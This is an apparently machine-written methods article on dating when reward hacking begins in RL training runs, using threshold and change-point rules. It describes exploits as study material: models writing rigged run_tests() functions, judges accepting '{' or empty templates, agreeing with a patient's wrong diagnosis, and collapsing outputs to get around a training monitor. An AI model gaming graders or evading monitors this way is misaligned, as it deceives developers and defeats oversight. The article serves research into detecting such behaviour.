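# Dating the start of grader exploitation in a training run, and analysing time-to-exploit when some runs never exploit

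## What a training run records and what is being dated

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. An output that does this is called an exploit. For example, a coding model may tamper with the tests that check its program. The grader is whatever assigns the reward: unit tests, a rule-based checker, a reward model (a network that imitates human ratings) or a language model acting as judge. Exploits are usually rare when training begins and may make up most of the outputs by the end. Researchers want to know at which training step this change happened, and they call that step the onset. Two people looking at the same run can place the onset dozens of steps apart without either being wrong, because "the model discovered the exploit" can describe several different events.

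### The training loop

A run starts from a language model that can already do some of the task. At each step, the training software draws a batch of prompts, and the model writes several outputs for each. The grader gives every output a number, the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with high reward become more likely and outputs with low reward less likely, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. The run ends when it reaches its training budget, a number of steps that the researchers set beforehand.

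In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small open-weight models this way on LeetCode programming puzzles. By default, each step used 16 puzzles with 16 outputs each, or 256 outputs, so a run of 200 steps produced over 50,000 programs.

The optimiser in those runs was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method it replaced trains a second network to predict the reward and credits an output for beating the prediction. GRPO needs no such network, because it compares each output with the other outputs to the same prompt. If a group of G outputs receives the rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

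Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

The update makes every token of the output more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a strength proportional to the size of Aᵢ. Clipping limits how far one batch can move an output's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

Suppose the grader gives each output a reward of 1 or 0, and k of the G outputs get 1. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that each rewarded output then has an advantage of √((G−k)/k), and each of the others has −√(k/(G−k)). For groups of 16, the values are as follows.

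| Rewarded outputs (of 16) | Advantage of each rewarded output | Advantage of each other output | Sum over the rewarded outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

A lone success has the largest advantage in the table. Subtracting the group mean gives 0.94, and dividing by the group's small standard deviation, 0.24, raises this to 3.87. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, concludes more generally that GRPO reinforces successes more than it penalises failures as long as successes are in the minority. He also proves that, for an idealised version of the algorithm, the probability of success settles above its starting value.

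This is useful when the rare success is a correct program, since the model should learn from one correct program among fifteen wrong ones. But "success" in the proof means a reward of 1, so it includes any exploit that gets that reward. The exploit's reward does not have to be especially high, either. A group with one reward of 3.5 and fifteen of 0.5 has the same advantages as a group with one reward of 1 and fifteen of 0, because the normalisation removes both the offset and the scale.

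The growth is also self-reinforcing, because the update directly reinforces exploits only in groups that contain one, and such groups become more common as the exploit rate rises. If the model exploits the grader in 0.1% of its outputs, a group of 16 contains an exploit 1.6% of the time. At an exploit rate of 1% the figure is 15%, and at 5% it is 56%. Once nearly all outputs are exploits, the rewards within a group no longer differ, and the update stops reinforcing exploits.

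Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes this course in a toy setting. The experiment gave a one-billion-parameter model a hidden reward for using an arbitrary word, such as "silver", in short compositions about something else. The share of outputs containing the word stayed near zero for a while, then climbed to about half in roughly 20 steps. The within-group variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of when the word took over, then collapsed. This timing is expected, because the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is greatest at a rate of one half. Low starting rates delayed the climb but did not prevent it. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of the model's stories about an ancient forest before training and in 47.7% by step 100.

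An exploit's advantage depends on the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. If the model cannot solve a puzzle, a lone exploit gets the full advantage of 3.87. If seven of the other fifteen outputs are correct solutions, the exploit's advantage falls to 1.00. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods because the advantage is computed entirely by comparing those samples. More samples also give more chances to draw a rare exploit.

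Luck plays a large part in the early stage. When only one output in a group succeeds, the whole positive part of the update comes from that output, so the update also reinforces whatever else the output happened to contain. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* shows that such updates are noisy. This is probably one reason why Deng and colleagues got different onsets from repeated runs with the same starting model, data order and settings.

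### What a run leaves behind

Every run leaves a curve of the proxy reward, the score on which the model trains. The curve alone is poor evidence of exploitation, because honest improvement also raises it. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports a run meant to teach a model to propose scientific ideas. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. When the developers read the outputs with full reward, they found empty templates with a phrase such as "your answer here" where the idea should have been. The judge could see the abstract of the real paper, so it filled in the missing idea from the abstract and scored the match as perfect.

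The transcripts, the stored text of prompts and outputs, settled the matter there. Many teams keep transcripts along with the score of each output, but someone has to read them or run a program over them to label the exploits. These labels are needed to compute an exploit rate, the share of sampled outputs at a given step that are exploits.

Periodic evaluations provide evidence that does not depend on the grader. In one experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), a model learned to follow its answer with an unrelated problem it had already solved. The reward model scored the added problem and gave full marks, so the training reward reached its maximum while accuracy on the test set fell to almost zero. However, evaluations run only at intervals and on limited samples. If one output in 256 is an exploit, an evaluation of 100 outputs has about a two in three chance of containing none.

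A clean reward, meaning a separate score of true quality that the model does not train on, would make dating easy. Ordinary runs lack one because developers who had a reliable measure of quality would train on it. Researchers get around this by planting the flaw themselves. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) took the score from a language model that grades against written criteria and added a fixed bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They can then subtract the known bonus and plot the two scores separately. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the logs contain the difference between the rewards from an insecure and a secure version of the same program checker. Wang and colleagues point out that their clean score is free only of the bias they added,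 and it still comes from a language model with biases of its own.

### One loophole and four dates

One of the two environments that Deng and colleagues built has a flaw that lets the model supply its own tests. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but does not show the function. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the environment runs that version as well. A program earns 0.5 if it compiles and another 3 if it passes either the real tests or the model's own.

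An honest solution therefore earns 3.5. An honest failure, which is a wrong program with no tampering, earns at most 0.5. An exploit is a wrong program with a run_tests() that lets it through, and it also earns 3.5. In an attempted exploit, the model writes a rigged test function but earns no more than for an honest failure, for example because its program fails even the rigged test.

Deng and colleagues identify rigged test functions by checking how they behave, without guessing at motives. They count a run_tests() function as harmful if it accepts a placeholder program that only returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real test suite. Their label "hack" covers attempted exploits and also correct programs that come with a harmful test function, because they take the tampering to show intent. Under the narrower definition of exploit used above, a correct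 program is not an exploit, regardless of what comes with it. Two studies can therefore report different exploit rates at a given step from the same outputs.

An honest failure can also look like an exploit. In Deng and colleagues' second environment, the loophole lets a program earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the prompt, and a genuine but faulty attempt may do the same. They label such an attempt "other" and reserve "hack" for programs that pass all the printed examples and none of the remaining tests.

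An invented run in the run_tests() environment produces 256 outputs per step. At step 9 one output defines its own run_tests(), but the function crashes and the program earns 0.5. At step 21 a wrong program defines a run_tests() that checks nothing. It earns 3.5 while the other fifteen outputs in its group earn 0.5, so it gets an advantage of 3.87 and the update raises its probability. Over the next forty steps, most batches contain no exploits and the rest contain one or two. From step 64 the count goes 3, 5, 9 and keeps climbing. At step 88 it is 131, more than half the batch.

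The model first attempted the exploit at step 9 and was first rewarded for it at step 21. Exploits began sustained growth at step 64 and became dominant at step 88. Any of these four steps could reasonably be called the point when the model discovered the exploit, yet the last is almost ten times as late as the first.

When the first exploit attempt appears depends as much on how many outputs are sampled as on the model. If a model exploits the grader at a constant rate of 0.1%, a step with 256 outputs has a 23% chance of containing at least one exploit, so the first should appear after four or five steps. For the same model with 1,024 outputs per step, the largest setting that Deng and colleagues used, the chance is 64%, and the first should appear after one or two steps. EleutherAI reasons that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the exploit's probability is small enough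 relative to the total number of outputs in the run.

Training can begin to reinforce the exploit once it is first rewarded, but not if every other output in the group is a correct solution, because the rewards are then equal and the advantage is zero. The model can also start writing its own test function more often before any exploit has been rewarded, since a correct program that contains one receives a reward of 3.5 and the update reinforces the whole text.

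Once an exploit has appeared, its frequency can grow quickly or slowly, for reasons unrelated to how long it took to appear. Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" for how readily an exploit appears and "exploitability" for how readily it then grows. In nearly all of their runs that hacked, the planted feature became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was a bonus for a rigid output format on an instruction-following dataset. Even when asked directly for that format, the model they trained produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with 95% or more for the other features, and they attribute the slower growth to this difference.

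Dominance is the easiest of the four to see in a noisy curve, and a few mislabelled outputs barely affect it. It is also the furthest from what people ordinarily mean by discovery. One of Prime Intellect's hidden words, "whisper", appeared in 83.59% of the forest stories before training, so it was dominant at step 0 without any discovery during the run. Dominance may also not last. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe a long run that learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again, more robustly.

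### What the date is for

The most common use of these dates is to compare training recipes. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to pick four orderings of the training puzzles that should delay hacking, then tested them in real training runs. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than under four ordinary orderings. For a comparison like this, dating the same moment in every run matters more than which moment is chosen. However, an ordering that delays the first rewarded hack and one that slows the growth of hacking afterwards could have the same date.

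Testing a detector requires a reference date for the start of hacking. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads a log of steps, inputs, outputs and scores and identifies the step where hacking began. They score its answer against an onset computed from the planted bonus. The result of such a test depends on which moment is used as the reference. In the invented run, a detector that raises an alarm at step 64 is on time if the reference is the start of growth, but 24 steps early if the reference is dominance.

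A developer may also want to know which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to keep. Deng and colleagues measured how often their models wrote correct code without hacking before the onset, as if they had stopped each run there. But their onset is the step at which half of the outputs are hacks, so the last checkpoint before it can hack almost half the time. A developer who wants a model that hardly ever hacks would have to stop near the start of growth, at about step 64 in the invented run.

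The last use of an onset date is to help find out how exploitation affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding that models that learn to hack coding tasks also misbehave in unrelated tests. For one run, they measured misbehaviour at every checkpoint and compared it with the hacking rate. For the others, they hand-picked a checkpoint just after hacking had peaked. Misbehaviour rose in some tests and some models, but not consistently. In two of the four models, it had already risen before reinforcement learning, after training on synthetic documents about reward hacks. The onset date is needed to identify such earlier changes, which exploitation cannot have caused.

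Some runs reach the end of their training budget without an onset, as happened in two of the eight combinations of dataset and planted bias that Wang and colleagues tried. Such a run shows only that any onset would have come after the last step.

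## Onset as the step where the exploit rate crosses a threshold

A threshold rule places the onset at the first step where the exploit rate reaches a chosen level. In the invented run above, a 2% threshold puts the onset at step 66, when 9 of the 256 outputs are exploits, and a 50% threshold puts it at step 88.

The main argument for a threshold rule is that anyone who applies it to the same counts gets the same step. Wang and colleagues adopted thresholds because dates that people read off noisy training curves are not reproducible.

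Dating onset with a threshold also takes little work. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs with more than 19.3 million outputs, far too many for anyone to read. Their environments already execute every program, so labelling the exploits takes little extra work, and a few lines of code can then apply the threshold to every run.

The exploit rate also means the same thing in every run, unlike the reward. A reward of 3.5 is the maximum in the run_tests() environment but impossible under a grader that gives only 0 or 1, whereas an exploit rate of 50% means under either grader that half of the outputs are exploits. The basic rule needs no data from after the crossing, so the training software can apply it during the run and stop the run when the rate crosses the threshold.

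### The formula and what it leaves open

Let H(t) be the exploit rate at step t. For a threshold τ, the onset is

t_τ = min{t : H(t) ≥ τ},

which is the smallest t for which H(t) is at least τ. If no step qualifies, the run has no onset within its budget.

Two studies can use this formula with the same τ and still find different onset steps for the same run, because the formula leaves five choices open. Researchers have to decide which outputs count as exploits (the numerator) and which outputs to include in the total (the denominator). They can also subtract the exploit rate the model had before training (the baseline), average neighbouring steps before comparing them with τ (smoothing), and require the rate to stay above τ for some time (persistence).

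Even the choice between "at least" and "over" in the threshold's definition can change the onset step. With 256 outputs, a 2% threshold requires six exploits either way, since 2% of 256 is 5.12. With 100 outputs, "at least 2%" requires two exploits and "over 2%" requires three. If the true rate is 1%, 26% of such samples will have two or more exploits by chance, and 8% will have three or more.

### Low, high and moving thresholds

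The best-known low threshold comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They place the onset where more than 2% of the episodes in a training step are hacks. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. They compare this onset with the model's scores during training on tests of misaligned behaviour, such as cooperating with malicious actors or attempting sabotage. The scores rise sharply at about the point where the model learns to hack. Golechha and colleagues later tried to reproduce this finding.

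A low threshold is better suited to testing whether hacking started before misaligned behaviour. If misaligned behaviour starts to rise when 5% of episodes are hacks, a 50% threshold would date the hacking after the misbehaviour, as if something else had caused it. But a few stray exploits can cross a low threshold, which would date the hacking too early and make the misbehaviour seem to lag behind it.

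Deng and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.5 to date when exploitation becomes dominant. A handful of exploits cannot trigger this rule, but it triggers well after the exploit rate has started to rise.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, use a rule with no fixed exploit percentage. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in three environments, one of which has the run_tests() loophole and the same rewards as before. They were studying monitors, classifiers that flag suspected hacks during training so that the software can penalise or discard them. They count a model as reward hacking at a given step if its exploits outnumber its correct answers, or if its share of correct answers has fallen below half the untrained model's, which means below about 6%.

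The first condition is easy to interpret in the coding environment, where an exploit and a correct program both earn 3.5. Once exploits outnumber correct programs, most of the top rewards go to exploits. The threshold is in effect the model's current success rate, which changes during training. The model solved about 35% of the problems when hacking broke out, so exploits had to pass roughly that level. On an easier set of problems, where the untrained model starts at 49%, they would have to pass about half. Wong and colleagues found that hacking came an average of 70 steps later on the easier set than on their standard one. They suggest that the additional correct answers hold hacking back, which is plausible, but some of the delay could come from the higher threshold.

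The second condition covers runs in which training collapsed into worthless outputs, such as a program that only prints "Hello, world!", an empty response or a long stretch of blank lines. This happened in 12 of Wong and colleagues' 670 runs. None of these outputs is an exploit, so the runs would count as clean under a threshold on the exploit rate. Wong and colleagues count them as hacked because the collapse was usually a way around the monitor. The monitor penalised most outputs, including honest attempts that it flagged by mistake, and a worthless output that escaped the penalty scored higher than a wrong but honest program.

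The rule therefore classifies the state of a run, and the date of first crossing is only one of its possible outputs. Wong and colleagues mostly use it to report the percentage of runs that hacked or collapsed under each monitor, and counting collapses makes sense for that purpose. Counting them can mislead when the goal is to date exploitation. Two of the 12 collapses happened in runs with partial credit for each test passed, and one of those two runs met the second condition even though its version of the environment had no loophole to exploit.

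A hacking state can also end, but the formula records only the first crossing of the threshold. Golechha and colleagues report a run that hacked, collapsed and hacked again, and the formula would miss both the collapse and the return to hacking. Wong and colleagues' rule would probably keep this run in the hacking state through the collapse, since almost no reward means almost no correct answers.

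### What to count, and out of how many

The run_tests() environment shows how much depends on the numerator. Wong and colleagues sort its outputs into five categories:

| Category | Passes the real tests | Writes its own run_tests() | Passes its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | – |
| Correct, with attempted hack | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward hack | no | yes | yes |
| Attempted hack | no | yes | no |
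| Incorrect | no | no | – |

Only the third row is an exploit in the sense used here. In an earlier version of the environment, about 79% of the trained model's responses on test problems fell into that row. Another 14% were correct programs that also included their own test function, so the model tried to replace the tests in about 93% of its responses. The rate crosses a 90% threshold only if these correct programs are counted along with the exploits.

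The two counts can also move differently over time. Late in some of those earlier runs, correct programs with a replaced test function became rarer and plain exploits became more common, so the exploit rate kept rising even though the model was replacing the tests about as often as before. This kind of rise means that the model has stopped solving problems it used to solve, and it is a poor sign of when the model learned to replace the tests.

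An experiment with a perfect monitor suggests that the wider count is the better guide to what training reinforces. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every exploit from the update, but hacking still began in four of ten runs. The label covered only full exploits, so failed attempts and correct programs with a replaced test function stayed in the update. In the run they show in detail, these two kinds came to make up most of the remaining outputs, so test replacement had spread through outputs that the narrow label does not count.

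The first attempt and the first success also occur at different points within a single task. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 trajectories, which are records of an AI agent working through one task, and found reward hacking in 314 of them. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the trajectory, and the median first success came 76% of the way through. These figures don't show at which training step hacking begins, but a rule that dates "the first hack" in a trajectory has to specify whether it means the first attempt or the first success.

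When the grader is a language model, the number of outputs counted as exploits may depend on the grader as well as the model being trained. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems against judges that sometimes accept a lone "{" as a correct answer. An output counts as an exploit only if it matches a known pattern, is wrong according to a separate rule-based checker and gets past the judge. If the judge accepts "{" on half of the problems, a model that answers "{" every time has an exploit rate of only 50%.

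The exploit rate is usually calculated over every output in the training batch. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the share of outputs with a near-maximal score, at least 0.99, that show the planted feature. They exclude lower-scoring outputs because they want to know how outputs come to earn high rewards. Suppose that 40 of 256 outputs score that highly and 8 of the 40 are exploits. The exploit rate is then 3% of the batch but 20% of the high scorers, so it is far below a 15% threshold by the first measure but has already crossed it by the second.

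The exploit share of high-scoring outputs is noisy when few outputs score highly, so Wang and colleagues leave it undefined unless at least 20 do. The share also depends on the number of honest successes. Ten exploits are 25% of the high scorers if there are 30 honest successes, but 10% if there are 90. A model that is getting better at the task can therefore drop back below a threshold without exploiting the grader any less.

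The batch may also contain prompts on which no exploit is possible. In the medical environment of Wong and colleagues, the model answers patients' questions and earns half of the full reward for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests. Only half of the training questions suggest a wrong diagnosis. A model that always agreed with the wrong diagnosis would have an exploit rate of about 50% across all outputs and 100% across the outputs where an exploit was possible. Whether it crossed a threshold of 50% on all outputs would depend on how many questions with a wrong suggestion each batch happened to contain.

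### Behaviour that was there before training

In that medical environment, the untrained model already agrees with some wrong suggestions, so Wong and colleagues measure how far the hacking rate changes rather than count the runs in which hacking appears. A threshold rule that ignores the baseline may give an onset at step 0. For example, Prime Intellect's hidden word "whisper" had a rate of 83% before training, so any threshold up to 83% would give an onset at step 0.

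The usual remedy is to compare the rise from step 0, H(t) − H(0), with τ. Lyu and colleagues require a rise of 0.05, so that errors the judge makes from the start do not count as hacking. If H(0) is high, the rate may not have room to rise by τ. "Whisper" could rise by less than 17 percentage points, so it could never meet a threshold of 20. H(0) is also an estimate, and the same sampling error affects every later comparison in the run. If the true starting rate is 4%, a sample of 200 outputs gives a standard error of about 1.4 points.

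*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of agents that can tamper with their own reward, compares the exploit rate with a fixed threshold of 1/7 + 0.05, or about 19%. The rate is the share of steps on which the agent chooses an action called "done". The 1/7 is presumably the rate expected from choosing at random among seven actions. A rate above the threshold is hard to attribute to random behaviour, but the rule can miss frequent tampering that stays below it. In one setting, the median agent ended training with "done" on 18.9% of its steps, just under the threshold. In matched control runs where "done" had no effect, the median was 1.9%. Compared with those controls, the agents had clearly learned to use the action.

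Control runs roughly double the cost, but they are probably the best baseline for a team that can afford them, because they also capture changes that training would have caused without the loophole. Wong and colleagues ran such controls by training the same model in a version of each environment without the loophole.

### How often chance alone crosses the line

The exploit rate at each step comes from a finite sample, so it can exceed a threshold while the true rate stays below it. Take a model that exploits the grader in 1% of its outputs and never changes, with 256 outputs per step and an onset rule of "over 2%". The rule needs six exploits in a batch, and the expected number is 2.56. If each output is an independent draw, the number of exploits follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of six or more is

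1 − Σ (k = 0 to 5) C(256, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99²⁵⁶⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.045.

A single step therefore crosses the threshold by accident 4.5% of the time. The rule takes the first crossing in the whole run, so every step adds another chance of a false onset. The probability that none of 100 steps crosses is 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. The rule therefore has about a 99% chance of reporting an onset in a 100-step run that has no real one, and about half the time it does so within the first 15 steps.

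Requiring two consecutive crossings helps a great deal. A given pair of steps crosses by chance with probability 0.045², or 0.2%. There are 99 such pairs in 100 steps, and because they overlap the exact answer takes a short recursion. If p is the chance that one step crosses, the probability f(n) of getting through n steps without two crossings in a row is

f(n) = (1 − p) · f(n−1) + p(1 − p) · f(n−2), with f(0) = f(1) = 1.

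For p = 0.045 and n = 100, this gives 0.82, so the chance of a false onset is 18%. Requiring three crossings in a row would reduce that chance to about 1%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, always with the rule "over 2%".

| Outputs per step | True exploit rate | One step crosses | Some step in 100 crosses | Two consecutive steps in 100 cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1% | 4.5% | 99% | 18% |
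| 256 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 18% | 0.04% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 0.2% | 18% | 0.04% |
| 256, exploits concentrated in a few prompts | 1% | 15% | over 99.9% | 87% |

Halving the true exploit rate and quadrupling the batch size give nearly the same protection against crossing the threshold by chance. Batch size therefore affects the onset date even when the rule and the model's behaviour are the same. The "over 2%" rule tends to give earlier onsets with small batches because the measured rate is noisier.

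The last row drops the assumption of independent draws, which is unrealistic because the 256 outputs answer only 16 prompts. Suppose the model exploits the grader 16% of the time on one prompt in 16 and never on the others. The average rate is still 1%, but a batch with two or three such prompts will often cross the threshold. False crossings become more than three times as common, and requiring two in a row no longer gives much protection. The remedy is a fixed set of evaluation prompts, which keeps the mix the same from step to step. Lyu and colleagues evaluate on the same 100 problems every ten steps.

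These figures apply only when the true rate is already close to the threshold. In the earlier version of Wong and colleagues' environment, the untrained model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. At that rate, fewer than one batch in a million would contain six such responses. The 2% rule is therefore quite safe for an exploit that is almost absent at first, but unsafe for one with a noticeable baseline rate or when the labelling program flags 1% of outputs by mistake. Such labelling errors produce the same false crossings in a model that never exploits anything.

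Requiring two consecutive crossings delays the estimated onset only slightly when the change is real. If the true rate jumps to 3%, each step has a 78% chance of crossing the threshold. The one-step rule then dates the jump about 0.3 steps late on average, and the two-step rule about 0.9 steps late, if onset is defined as the first of the two crossings. The two-step rule can't identify the onset until the second crossing, which matters to a developer who wants to stop the run at once. With evaluations every ten steps, the wait is ten steps.

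Lyu and colleagues also require the exploit rate to meet the threshold at two consecutive evaluations. This rule gave 9 onsets in the 24 core runs. Requiring only one evaluation would have given 10, and also halving the threshold would have given 12. The additional onsets were single-evaluation rises of 5 to 13 outputs in 200. Some may have been noise and others real exploits that died out, but the counts don't show which.

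Smoothing also reduces noise, by pooling outputs from neighbouring steps. Wang and colleagues average each step with the two before it and the two after it. In the example above, this raises the sample from 256 outputs to 1,280, and the chance that a given window crosses 2% by noise alone falls to 0.07%. Over the 96 full windows in 100 steps, the chance of a false onset is at most 7%, compared with 18% for two consecutive crossings. However, a window that includes later steps can date a sudden change too early. If the exploit rate jumps from 0 to 20%, the average passes 2% two steps before the jump. A window that excludes later steps avoids this but detects gradual growth later.

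Wang and colleagues add a further safeguard by requiring both that the planted feature is common enough among the high-scoring outputs and that the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean reward is large enough. A favoured word, for example, can be common in good answers without any hacking, and the gap requirement guards against mistaking it for hacking while the bonus is still a small part of the reward. Ordinary runs lack a clean reward, so they can't use this safeguard.

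Noise matters much less with a high threshold. At a true rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the count in 256 independent outputs is 8, or about 3 percentage points. In Prime Intellect's toy experiment, the share of outputs with the hidden word rose to about half in roughly 20 steps, or 2 to 3 points per step. A 3-point error would therefore move the onset date by only a step or two.

### The charge of arbitrariness

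The standard objection to all of these rules is that nothing special happens at the chosen threshold. A model does not change in kind when its exploit rate goes from 1.9% to 2.1%, or from 49% to 51%. After seeing the curves, someone could also choose a high threshold to get a late onset or a low one to get an early onset.

Fixing the rule in advance deals with the second half of this. It also lets researchers use a threshold to make testable predictions. Lyu and colleagues fixed their rule and then, before ten further runs, recorded which loophole they expected the model to exploit first and the window of steps in which they expected onset. They predicted the right loophole in nine runs, and onset fell inside the window in all nine. Their threshold, a rise of 0.05, is arbitrary, but the onset dates it gave were regular enough to predict.

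Any single threshold is arbitrary, so the usual response is to repeat the analysis at several thresholds and see whether the conclusion holds. Wang and colleagues specify 12 pairs of thresholds and take the onset that occurs most often among them. Lyu and colleagues vary their threshold from 0.025 to 0.10, and their main result hardly changes. If one training recipe delays hacking at every threshold from 2% to 50%, the choice of threshold matters much less.

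The choice of τ can change which recipe appears to hack first. Suppose that recipe A reaches an exploit rate of 2% at step 40 and 50% at step 120, while recipe B reaches 2% at step 60 and 50% at step 90. A hacks first if τ is 2%, but B does if τ is 50%. The exploit appears sooner under A and grows faster under B, so no single τ settles which recipe hacks earlier, and the reader needs both dates.

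Wong and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern when they compared full reward for passing every test with partial credit for each test passed. Hacking broke out slightly later with partial credit, although the difference was not statistically significant. The first exploit did not come later. The first 50 exploits also had smaller advantages with partial credit, probably because other outputs in the group also earned some reward. A single threshold would have shown the delay, but not that it arose between the first exploit and the breakout.

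A sweep over τ does not test the other choices. It normally keeps the same numerator, but in the run_tests() environment either 79% or 93% of the responses count, depending on the numerator used. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that a report on reward hacking give its unit of analysis, its number of independent runs and its rule for deciding what is an exploit. A report that gives an onset date should also state the threshold, baseline, smoothing, persistence and number of outputs per step. Without the number of outputs, readers cannot work out how often the onset rule would have been met by chance.

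## Onset as a change in the reward or exploit curve

A threshold rule finds the step at which the exploit rate passes a chosen level. Curve-based dating uses the data to estimate a change point, the step at which the run's statistical behaviour changes. This is the more natural way to date when training began to favour the exploit, because the answer should depend on the run and not on whether a researcher prefers 2% or 50%.

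Change-point methods can also date onsets that thresholds miss. Prime Intellect's hidden word "whisper" was too common before training to rise by 20 percentage points, but a change-point method could still locate a rise from 83% to 95%, which would be a clear change in behaviour. The estimate also uses every step of the run, so one unusual batch, which can cross a low threshold, has little effect on a fit to a hundred batches.

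### Fitting a single break

The simplest model assumes that a run had one exploit rate up to some step and another rate from then on. *A procedure for the change point problem in parametric models* (2011) sets out this model for counts like the number of exploits per batch. The software tries each step as the possible onset. It estimates one rate from all the outputs before that step and a second from all the outputs from that step onwards, then calculates how probable the observed counts are under those two rates. The estimated onset is the step for which the counts are most probable.

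For a stretch of the run with n outputs and k exploits, the best-fitting rate is k/n, and the log-likelihood at that rate is

ℓ(k, n) = k · ln(k/n) + (n − k) · ln(1 − k/n),

apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate. Suppose a run has 12 steps of 100 outputs, with exploit counts of 1, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 8, 11, 9, 12, 10 and 10. A single rate for the whole run would be 5.5%. The table gives the improvement over that single rate, measured as twice the rise in log-likelihood.

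| First step at the new rate | Rate before | Rate from then on | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.8% | 30.2 |
| 6 | 1.0% | 8.7% | 40.9 |
| 7 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 53.9 |
| 8 | 2.0% | 10.4% | 40.1 |
| 9 | 3.1% | 10.3% | 24.2 |

The fit dates the onset to step 7 and also measures how strongly the data support that date. The counts are about 640 times less probable with the break at step 6, the next best candidate.

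Two rates always fit at least as well as one, as *Fast likelihood-based change point detection* (2023) points out, so the software reports a change only when the improvement in fit exceeds a cut-off. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) describes a common choice, the Bayesian information criterion, which sets a penalty of p · ln n for a break, where p is the number of parameters it adds and n is the number of data points. A break adds two parameters, its position and a second rate, so the penalty for 12 steps is 2 · ln 12, or 5.0. Counting the 1,200 outputs as the data points would raise it to 14.2. The improvement of 53.9 is well above both penalties.

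This cut-off is much less likely than a bare threshold to report a false onset by chance. In the earlier 100-step run with a constant exploit rate of 1%, the "over 2%" rule was almost certain to report one. For the same run, the penalty for a break is 2 · ln 100, or 9.2, and by the usual approximation a false rise exceeds it at any one candidate step about 0.12% of the time. Over 99 candidates, the chance of a false onset is at most about 12%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring candidates share nearly all of their data.

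However, the fit can detect changes that are too small to matter. If the exploit rate rises from 1% to 1.5% halfway through a 200-step run with 256 outputs per step, the expected improvement in fit is about 26, against a penalty of 10.6. Few people would call that the start of reward hacking. Requiring a minimum rise would exclude such changes but reintroduce an arbitrary threshold. That threshold would determine only whether a change counts as an onset, and the date of the change would still be estimated from the data.

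### Several breaks

A fit with a single break is inadequate for a run like the one Golechha and colleagues describe, in which the model learned to hack, collapsed and learned to hack again, because it gives only one date for two rises and a fall. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) deliberately produced a similar history. It took a model that had learned to exploit its grader, trained it on the true reward for 80 steps, and then restored the flawed grader. The exploit rate climbed from 3% back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

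The usual extension divides the run into any number of stretches, gives each its own rate, and charges a fixed penalty β for every break. Let C(s+1, t) be the cost of treating steps s+1 to t as one stretch, which is −2ℓ for that stretch. The lowest total cost for the first t steps is then

F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(s+1, t) + β], with F(0) = −β.

Here s is the last step before the most recent break. The software computes F(1), F(2) and so on, records the best s for each, and then finds the breaks by tracing the recorded values back from the end of the run.

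Killick and colleagues' version, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), saves work by discarding candidate positions for the latest break. If F(s) + C(s+1, t) is at least as large as F(t), then s can never again be the best position, so the software can drop it. PELT matters most for very long series such as genomes. A 200-step run has only 20,100 possible stretches, so a computer can calculate C for all of them.

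The search is exact, which matters for training runs. The older method, binary segmentation, finds the best single break, splits the data there and repeats the search on each part. Killick and colleagues note that this does not always find the division with the lowest total cost, because it never revisits the first split.

If the curve has several breaks, the analyst still has to choose which one to call the onset. The first rise may not be the right choice, because a small early rise can fade before a later rise after which exploitation dominates the run.

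### A jump or a bend

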